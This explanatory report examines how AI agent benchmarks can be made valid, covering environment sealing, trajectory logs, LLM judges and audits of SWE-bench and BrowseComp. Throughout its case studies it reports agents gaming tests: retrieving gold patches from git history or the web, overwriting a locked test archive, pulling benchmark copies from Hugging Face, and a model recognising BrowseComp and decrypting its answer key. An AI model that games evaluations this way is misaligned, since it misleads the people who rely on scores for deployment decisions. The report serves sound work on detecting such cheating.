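# Designing valid evaluations for AI agents: environment controls, trajectory logging and judge reliability

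## What an agent evaluation measures and when its result is valid

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads an instruction, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, takes in the result and chooses the next action, until it submits its work or something stops it. An agent evaluation gives an agent a task, lets it act and grades what it produces. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading method, and the reported score is usually the share of tasks the agent passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores influence decisions about release, funding and deployment, although a pass or fail result leaves out everything the agent did to reach it.

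### One task from start to finish

Suppose a benchmark contains this task. A folder holds orders.csv, a list of a shop's orders for March, and total.py, a program meant to add up the month's revenue. The program's total is too high because it includes refunded orders. The agent is instructed to fix the program and write the correct total to answer.txt. The task's author knows that the correct total is 48,310.50. The task is meant to test whether the agent can find and fix a bug.

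The run begins when the harness, the infrastructure that hosts and records the test, starts a fresh virtual computer and copies the two files into it. This computer, with its files, programs and network connections, is the agent's environment. The scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code wrapped around the model) sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with a command to display total.py, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. The model then sends a command to display the first lines of orders.csv, where one column marks some orders as refunded. The model edits the program to skip those rows, runs it, writes the result to answer.txt and submits. The harness sends answer.txt to the grader, here a few lines of code that compare the result with 48,310.50, and records a pass.

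Real tests follow the same pattern at greater length. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a set of hacking exercises in which each message from the model could contain private reasoning, a comment and a tool call. If a message contained no tool call, the scaffold inserted a stock prompt telling the model to continue. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right answer, ran out of room for text or used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Most attempts took between 100 and 800 messages. An attempt's trajectory is its full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations. The log is the stored record of that trajectory, along with the instructions, settings and grading.

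Several parties usually supply the parts of an agent evaluation. A developer such as OpenAI supplies the model, which the evaluator often accesses through another company that hosts it. The benchmark's creators write the tasks, prepare the environment and provide the grader. Whoever runs the test chooses the harness and the scaffold, though some benchmarks include their own scaffold. In Inspect, an open-source harness from UK AISI, a few lines of code specify a dataset of tasks, an agent with its tools, a scorer and a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). A score therefore reflects all of these parts together. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, changing the scaffold alone shifted GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

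An agent's results also vary between attempts, so evaluators repeat tasks. If an agent passes each independent attempt with probability p, its probability of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, called pass@k. Its probability of passing all k attempts is p^k, called pass^k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts and so has about a 42% chance of passing three in a row. Its chance of passing at least one of the three is 98%. Readers who don't know which measure a table uses can easily mistake an agent that passes occasionally for one that passes consistently.

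### Task validity and outcome validity

A pass is good evidence of ability only if the task and the grading both work as intended. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call these conditions task validity and outcome validity, and include both in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. A test has task validity when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity when a passing grade means that the agent did the task.

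Each tie can break in either direction. The shop task could go wrong like this:

| | Agent passes | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has the ability** | Correct result | Score too low. Task fault: orders.csv lacks the refund column, so nobody can find the right total. Grading fault: the grader rejects "48310.5" because it expects "48,310.50". |
| **Agent lacks the ability** | Score too high. Task fault: the author left the right total in a notes file. Grading fault: the grader only checks that answer.txt exists. | Correct result |

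An agent that could have fixed the program may still copy the total from the notes file. Its pass falls in the table's top-left cell as a correct result, but it isn't evidence that the agent has the ability, because an agent without it would also have passed by copying. An unearned pass is a passing grade, like this one, that does not show the tested ability.

Published benchmarks have had all these faults. SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% by doing so, without completing any of the jobs. In KernelBench, which asks for programs that run on graphics chips, the grader varied the numbers it fed to each program but never the shape or memory layout of the data. This inflated the measured rate of correct programs by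 about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section, which by contrast lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

A grader can also be too exact. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader penalised "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reports a score of 95% with the faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold. Grading explains only part of the increase. Kirgis and colleagues put the underestimate from overly strict number matching at 17%, and Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's results page, records that the new scaffold "drastically outperforms" the old one.

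Errors in opposite directions can't be relied on to cancel out, because they affect different agents. Loose tasks raise the score of an agent that takes every shortcut, but not of one that keeps to the spirit of the instructions. NIST, the US standards institute, makes this point about comparisons between models in *Background*, part of its work on evaluation cheating. Cheating here means trying to pass a task in a way that its rules or purpose exclude. The agent need not intend to cheat, because NIST argues that only the evaluator's intent matters to whether a measurement is valid. An agent can also cheat in this sense without breaking any written rule. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found agents that searched for the benchmark itself on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, instead of solving the task.

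*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a result as compromised only when there is evidence that the test exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the outcome. If the notes file is in the folder but the agent never opens it, the pass is still valid. The paper measures the shortcut's effect as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. An evaluator can get the second score by removing the shortcut and running the task again.

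### From a score to a decision

People want to know more about an agent than even a sound score can show. Kirgis and colleagues describe a chain of inferences from the score to the agent's ability, and from that ability to its usefulness at work and its safety in use. Internal validity is the soundness of the inference from score to ability, and it depends on task validity and outcome validity. External validity is the soundness of the inference from ability to usefulness. Whether the agent is safe to use is a separate question. An agent might repair total.py with code so tangled that no shop would keep it. Or it might repair the program neatly but also delete the refunded orders from the shop's records. The grader would record a pass in both cases because it checks only answer.txt.

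Both problems have occurred in practice. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by the evaluation group METR, which found that project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the solutions that passed on SWE-bench. They also cite customer-service agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

Whether a problem threatens internal or external validity depends on the claim. If a token limit cuts a hacking agent short, the result is not a valid measure of the best the agent can do. It is still a valid measure of how that agent performs under that limit, though it may not hold under other conditions, which is a matter of external validity. NIST discusses cheating as a threat to external validity, while Kirgis and colleagues class it as a threat to internal validity, as this report does.

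The benchmarks and test programmes discussed below mainly concern the inference from score to ability, which the other inferences depend on. Usefulness and safety are discussed where the logs provide evidence about them. The inference from score to ability is itself rarely secure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a score of 82% on several well-known agent benchmarks does not establish 82% of the intended ability, because nobody has assessed how well their grading captures that ability. It also warns against lowering the score by an invented amount. It is more honest to report that the grading has not been assessed.

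### Four safeguards

The most direct protection is to put the answers and the grader out of the agent's reach. Evaluators can delete leftover solutions, start each attempt from a clean copy, lock the files used in scoring and limit internet access. These steps keep shortcuts the evaluators foresaw from inflating scores. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history of earlier attempts, a history that a clean start would have removed. Restrictions don't fix a flawed grader or contamination from training, where the model has already memorised the answer. They can also push scores too low by blocking legitimate work. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, agents in its tests used the internet mostly to install software. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, therefore decided to run coding tests offline but to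 let agents in hacking tests install packages and visit approved sites.

Later checks depend on a record of the run. A log complete enough to reconstruct the attempt can reveal scores that are too high or too low, though recording alone does not correct them. UK AISI examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. About 30% of one model's attempts had roughly 800 messages each, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The pass rate counted these refusals as failures, so the institute could not tell whether the model could solve the tasks. A log is weaker evidence when it does not show the decisive step. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, trace answers back through logs to see whether the agent computed them. They acknowledge that an invented value looks computed if the agent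 has a program write it out.

Much of what agents produce is too varied for simple code to grade and too long for people to read, so evaluators use a judge, a language model that grades an attempt or labels behaviour in a log. To validate the judge, they compare its verdicts with expert labels, which are qualified people's verdicts on the same material. The examples should preferably be ones that nobody used while writing the judge's instructions. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the experts confirm, and recall is the share of the experts' positives that the judge finds. The comparison shows whether a judge is too lenient, too strict or too easily swayed. Sediqin and colleagues cite work on agents that falsely report success, in which judges gave too much weight to confident language and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination.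 The measured agreement applies only to the kind of attempt in the sample. Even a judge that grades answers perfectly will pass a total that the agent copied from the notes file.

Human reviewers have the best chance of finding what nobody thought to look for. Zhu and colleagues advise them to inspect outliers, because an agent that keeps failing easy tasks may have been given impossible ones, and an agent that succeeds only on difficult tasks may have found a shortcut. Time limits how many logs people can read, and someone who reads 50 at random has about a 15% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one log out of 300. Evaluators therefore use scanners, which search automatically for one pattern, to choose which logs people read. NIST found it useful to start with scanners that flag too many logs and then remove the false alarms by hand. Reviewers also disagree with each other. Kirgis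 and colleagues report that two teams separately checked the same 50 customer-service tasks for faults and reached the same verdict on 41.

No single check can replace the others. Sediqin and colleagues examined 84 passes on a benchmark of professional tasks and checked whether the benchmark's own grader confirmed the result, whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent's closing report was true and whether five repeat runs gave similar scores. Only 19 passes, or 22.6%, met all four conditions, and many of the flagged tasks failed just one. The share that failed is not a cheating rate, because an honest pass fails the repetition check if the agent solves that task only occasionally.

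### Why question-and-answer tests need less of this

Fewer things can go wrong in a question-and-answer test than in an agent evaluation. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions, each given to the model with little more than a prompt template and four possible answers. The model has no folder to search and no test file to overwrite. Its reply is nearly the whole record, and a few lines of code can compare the chosen letter with the answer key. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which was not a statistically significant difference on so small a test.

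Memorised answers can undermine even fixed-question tests, and tests with free-text answers may need a judge, which must then be validated. More realistic tests need more checking. Shao and colleagues trace how benchmarks moved from fixed questions to sandboxes, copies of whole software projects and live environments. Each step added things that an agent could see or change, and evaluators had to check them. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations for related reasons. Many of its practices apply to them, but they also raise questions about agent reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration.

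## SWE-bench Verified: answers left in the environment and tests that miss errors

SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an agent receives a whole software project and a bug report, and must fix the bug. Scores on a screened subset, SWE-bench Verified, then became the main result usually reported for coding agents. Researchers have since found faults in this subset that can raise or lower scores, sometimes both on the same task.

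### How a bug report becomes a task

GitHub, where most open-source developers work, stores each project as a repository, which contains the project's files and a record of every saved change, or commit. Someone who finds a bug opens an issue describing it, and a developer submits a pull request, a proposed change that often includes new tests. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench collects issues that developers had already resolved this way. For each issue, it restores the repository to a commit from before the fix and uses the issue text as the instruction. It withholds the developer's fix, known as the gold patch, and the tests that came with it.

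According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the harness runs two sets of tests after the agent has edited the files, and the agent must pass every test in both. The agent never sees these tests. Those in the first set fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check that the bug is gone. Those in the second set pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check that the agent has not broken anything else.

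OpenAI created the Verified subset because many of the original tasks were unfair. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them, with three people on each task, and dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest. With the best scaffold, its model GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

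Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the tests reject many correct patches, and models have seen some of the solutions in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted a possible strategic motive, since contamination can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. Researchers had already documented two other faults that OpenAI's reasons don't cover. Fixes were left inside the environment, and wrong patches can pass the tests.

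### The fix in the repository's history

Git stores a project's history of commits in a hidden folder. Setting a project back to an old commit changes the visible files but leaves the later commits in that folder. An agent can list them with `git log --all` and print the contents of any of them with another command. SWE-bench's code was supposed to remove the commits made after each issue, but some remained, including ones that contained the fix.

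Kahn and colleagues found this problem in the logs and reported it in 2025 as issue 465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page. On a task from pytest, a Python testing tool, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the commit history, concluded that a later version had already fixed the bug and set out to apply the same fix. The grader could not have caught this, because a copied gold patch passes every test. Members of the SWE-bench team said they had read many logs without noticing the problem, and that only recent models had begun to exploit it. They issued new copies of the environments without the later commits and did more cleaning in early 2026.

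The team also said the fault had affected a tiny fraction of runs, an estimate based on a quick preliminary search. Nobody had an automatic way to check older logs. No before-and-after comparison for Verified seems to exist.

The closest measurement comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain ran agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified, and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. Cursor's copies of the environments predated the repair, so they still contained the later commits. Jain then repeated the tests in a sealed environment. The harness replaced the commit history with a single commit before the agent started and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked internet access, except to approved sites for installing software.

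| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, sealed | Drop on Pro | Drop on Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 point | under 1 point |

Jain also had a language model read all 731 of Opus 4.8's logs from Pro, without telling it which attempts had passed. It classified 63% of the passing attempts as having retrieved the fix. In 57% of all attempts the agent had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had found it in the repository's history. The web was therefore a much bigger leak than the one in issue 465. The software installed in the environment could also reveal that a fix existed. On one task an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug with a newer copy of the program, failed, concluded that the bug had already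 been fixed, and went looking for the fix.

The lookup rate overstates how much the shortcut raised the score. If Opus 4.8 retrieved the answer in 63% of its passes, that is about 400 tasks, but it solved only about 100 fewer in the sealed environment. It could apparently have fixed most of those bugs without help. The drop in score measures the effect better, though imperfectly, because sealing the environment also cut agents off from documentation that a programmer might fairly consult. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. He does not report how often people agreed with the model that classified the logs. Cursor also has an interest in the result, since it promotes its own private benchmark as the alternative.

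An agent with web access can still look for the answer online after the history has been cleaned. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes this happening on a Verified task. The local copy had been cleaned up, so the agent tried to download the repository of Django, a web framework, from GitHub and search it for the relevant change. Poolside, which develops coding models, considered blocking GitHub entirely but found this harder than expected.

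### Wrong patches that pass

Sealing the environment does not fix weak tests. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check the fix in that pull request. A benchmark also needs tests that catch the wrong fixes other people might write, which developers rarely have a reason to include.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives an example from Django. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Agents submitted 25 patches without the conversion, which fail when the password is numeric. All 25 passed because the original test uses only a text password.

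Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on how researchers look for it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues, who read 251 patches from an early agent on the original SWE-bench and judged that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. For Verified, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only some of each project's tests, so the researchers first ran the full test suites, then used a tool called PatchDiff to generate tests on which an agent's patch and the gold patch behave differently.

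Others have tried to strengthen the benchmark. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests and identified 26 Verified tasks whose tests were insufficient. It also found errors in the code that reads the test output. Correcting that code alone changed the verdict on 79 Verified patches, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to every passing patch from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard.

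| Check applied to passing patches on Verified | Patches checked | Failed or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All of the developers' own tests (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*) | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| PatchDiff's search for differences from the gold patch (same study) | 877 | 260 (29.6%) |
| *UTBoost*'s added tests, as rerun by Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) |
| Yu and colleagues' added tests | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

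The PatchDiff figure of 29.6% is not an error rate, because a patch can differ from the gold patch and still be right. When the researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. So between 29% and 95% of the patches in that sample were wrong.

Yu and colleagues are probably too confident in describing their 19.8% as semantically incorrect patches. When they reviewed the new tests, they found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the gold patch. They rewrote or removed these tests before arriving at 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. Some of these rejections are also debatable. In the Django example, the request, as the paper summarises it, is for a change in how the code is organised and does not mention numeric passwords. Still, when two of the researchers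 examined 100 rejected patches, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which are more serious than failing on an unusual input.

The effect on rankings is easier to establish. Under the stronger tests, the average score fell by 14.6 points and all 30 agents changed position. ByteDance's TRAE dropped from first place to fifth, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%. Even *UTBoost*'s much milder tests, which lowered scores by an average of 0.7 points, moved 24 of the 30 agents. Only 2.4 points had separated the original top five, so a difference of one or two places on that leaderboard meant very little.

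### Correct patches that fail, and fixes learned in training

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's 2026 audit covered 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or description. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced a detail of the original solution. One task is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't include that name, so a working patch that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described only one of the three issues that a change to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved, but its tests covered all three.

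Wu and colleagues point out that these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with. Epoch AI had judged Verified's error rate to be relatively low, and both findings can be true. OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks in its audit, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That error rate is tolerable when agents solve a third of the tasks. But the best score had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit, leaving about 95 tasks unsolved, most of which could be faulty. If all 82 were truly impossible, no agent could honestly score above about 84%.

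Some models solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including 31 that GPT-5.2 passed. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. This is contamination from training, and it helps models pass overly strict tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply names and details that the tests require but the issue doesn't mention.

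OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had seen the benchmark's tasks in training. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and 15 turns to elicit them from the other models. A judge labelled how much task-specific information each reply revealed, and a second judge checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced the code change and its line numbers. The results show that the models had seen some of the material in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

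Wu and colleagues recommend treating contamination and weak tests as separate problems, since a new task can have poor tests and every model may have memorised the solution to a well-tested one. Newer tasks help with contamination, and better tests help catch wrong patches.

### What maintainers would merge

These checks all test whether a patch works. A maintainer also cares whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated parts alone. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Whitfill and colleagues had maintainers judge agents' patches by that standard and found that the maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed.

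Four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in Verified (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. The patches were written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the gold patches, which the projects had merged years before. They worked in GitHub as usual but did not know who or what had written each patch.

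The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches. METR took this as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the benchmark's, compared with 35 points before it. The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% rate is based on 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals do not account for. However, the gap appeared in all three projects, and it persisted when METR counted as accepted any patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

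Reviewers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the bug or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5 wrote markedly lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

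Defenders of the benchmark could reply that it was never presented as a test of whether code is mergeable. The agents had one attempt, were not told that a maintainer would review the result, and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. METR accepts much of this. It does not claim that the agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. On this view, a rejection for poor style affects only external validity, meaning how well ability translates into usefulness, and the benchmark's score is still valid.

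The reply holds for rejections over style but not for the others. Passing is supposed to show that a patch fixes the bug and breaks nothing else, so a maintainer's rejection on either ground is evidence against the grading, provided the maintainer is right. The maintainers probably made some mistakes, because they could not run the project's tests. METR also checked whether the benchmark's tests fail valid patches. It had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed, and found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit found a far higher rate, but METR's sample was small and OpenAI had selected tasks that a model struggled with.

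The benchmark's stated purpose matters less if readers take its scores to mean more than that. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. METR's results are a good reason not to do that, but they are weaker evidence about progress over time. The gap seemed to be widening, but the trend was not significant at the 5% level and shrank when METR included only models that led the field when released.

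### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode

When OpenAI gave up on Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The required changes are larger, averaging 107 lines across four files. To limit contamination, the benchmark's creators chose projects whose licences restrict reuse of the code. They also added requirements and interface details to the task descriptions so agents would know more of what the tests expect.

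The protection against contamination partly worked. OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder cases on Pro than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. Pro is much harder for agents than Verified, but its tests let wrong patches through at a similar rate. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, the average score fell by 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

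OpenAI then audited Pro as it had audited Verified. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). The faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests that checked too little. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro in July 2026, five months after making it. Ganhotra, who argues that every leaderboard should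 carry an audit trail, notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

OpenAI's figures cast further doubt on the highest Pro scores. Both reviews found faults that should make tasks harder to pass in 23% to 25% of the benchmark, not counting tasks whose main fault was weak testing. An agent that failed all of these tasks could score at most about 77%. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in Jain's open environment and 73.0% in the sealed one. An agent may pass a broken task by guessing the missing detail, but the pattern is what one would expect if agents were finding the original fixes.

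Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026, which takes a different approach to grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also set the requirements a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any of them scores zero, and one that meets them all earns a score based on a longer list of criteria.

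Several of the checks address known faults in the SWE-bench family. A language model adapts the tests to the names an agent has chosen, so that a correct patch does not fail over a name like `get_annotation`. The harness runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail if they detect the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much, and a judge reviews code quality. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid alternative solution to confirm that it passes.

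Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at launch, 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Some of the difficulty is a matter of taste. On one task, Opus 4.8 used the required new function to print the first line of a multi-line warning and the ordinary error output for the rest. The program behaved correctly, but the patch failed a blocking requirement because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer could reasonably insist on using the function for every line, but the instructions didn't spell this out, which is close to what OpenAI counted as a fault in Verified.

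Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than on other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in their post the figure refers only to wrong solutions that pass. The figure comes from Cognition's own analysis, and the post does not report how often the judge agreed with maintainers. Internet access has also remained a problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives a score of zero to any run flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution. That rule depends on a person or program spotting the lookup in the log. Cognition has since moved on to version 2.0. It planned from the start to keep the tasks private to avoid contamination, which also makes it hard for outsiders to audit them as OpenAI audited Pro.

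## BrowseComp: testing web search when the answers are online

Cursor could restrict internet access on SWE-bench because an agent can fix most bugs without it. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web, so the agent needs web access. It can then also reach any page that reveals the benchmark's answers.

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are short, hard to find and easy to check. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent must name a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. It has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. Each clue fits so many papers that searching for it directly is nearly useless, but anyone who has the right title can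 confirm the clues from a few web pages. Human trainers wrote the questions, and the benchmark's creators confirmed that the ChatGPT of the time could not solve them, with or without browsing (*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025). The grader checks only the final answer.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the answer key

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the BrowseComp scores it had published a month earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 because an improved check for cheating had flagged correct answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes one such route, in which the model detected that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key.

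An agent that recognises the test can look for the benchmark's own files, so it doesn't need a web page that already pairs the question with its answer. This differs from an ordinary leak, where an agent can come across such a page while searching for the clues.

Anthropic had tested two set-ups. In one, a single agent searched the web, opened pages and ran code. In the other, a coordinating agent with no search tools of its own divided the work among subagents that had them. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives the corrections:

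| | Single agent | Multiple agents |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged by the improved check | 3 | 11 |
| What Anthropic did | Marked all 3 wrong | Blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again; 8 were still correct |
| Original score | 83.97% | 86.81% |
| Corrected score | 83.73% | 86.57% |

The changelog groups leaked answers and test recognition as "unintended solutions". It flagged answers to 0.87% of the questions in the multi-agent run and 0.24% in the single-agent run. Several agents searching in parallel may well find more leaks, but these figures are weak evidence of that because the 3 answers flagged in the single-agent run are only the cases that an earlier check had missed.

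Each correction lowered the number of correct answers by three, or about a quarter of a point, but only the multi-agent system got a second run. In that run, it solved most of its flagged questions without the leaks. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, as it did with the single agent's 3, the multi-agent score would have been 85.9%. The single agent might also have solved some of its 3 on a second try, so its corrected score may be slightly too low.

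People use BrowseComp scores to judge how well an agent finds facts that have no answer key. An agent that finds and decrypts the benchmark's answer key doesn't show that ability, even though doing so perhaps takes more skill than answering the question.

A quarter of a point matters more as scores approach the maximum. Natural20's newsletter *Mythos 5 just got released* reports 93.3% for a later multi-agent system from Anthropic, which leaves about 85 questions unsolved. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has no BrowseComp section.

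### Searches that leave pages behind

Anthropic's investigation also found that agents themselves contaminate the benchmark. Some commercial websites automatically turn each search into a permanent page, with the query in its address, and search engines index these pages. If an agent types part of a BrowseComp question into such a site, another agent working on the same question months later may find the resulting page. One agent recognized this and wrote, "Multiple AI agents have previously searched for this same puzzle".

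*Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares these pages to the scent trails that ants leave for each other. The pages can preserve an earlier agent's guesses or its way of breaking up the question, even when they don't contain the answer, and they may reveal to later agents that the question belongs to a test. The post predicts that the pages will accumulate with each run and cluster around similar phrases, since agents given the same question tend to try similar searches.

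It is unclear whether this affects scores. A commenter on the post asked how an agent would benefit from knowing that others had run the same search, and an earlier agent's wrong guess could just as easily mislead it. Blocking individual addresses doesn't help much because new searches create new ones. The post suggests checking such sites for a benchmark's questions before release and monitoring them afterward, or routing agents' searches through a system that leaves nothing on the public web.

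### How much leaks raise scores

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI made the first careful measurements in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They gave three of Perplexity's search agents the questions from Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA. The agents retrieved copies of these benchmarks from Hugging Face on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one log, the agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the benchmark and submitted that instead.

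Han and colleagues measured the effect of the leak by blocking Hugging Face and running these questions again, rather than comparing them with the rest, because they might be easier. With the site blocked, accuracy on them fell by about 15%, or at most half a point on Humanity's Last Exam as a whole. On GPQA, the agents did no better on questions where they had found a copy than on the others. Blocking the site still lowered Sonar Deep Research's score on those questions, an effect that did not show up in the simple comparison.

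Leaks outside Hugging Face would not show up in these counts. The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

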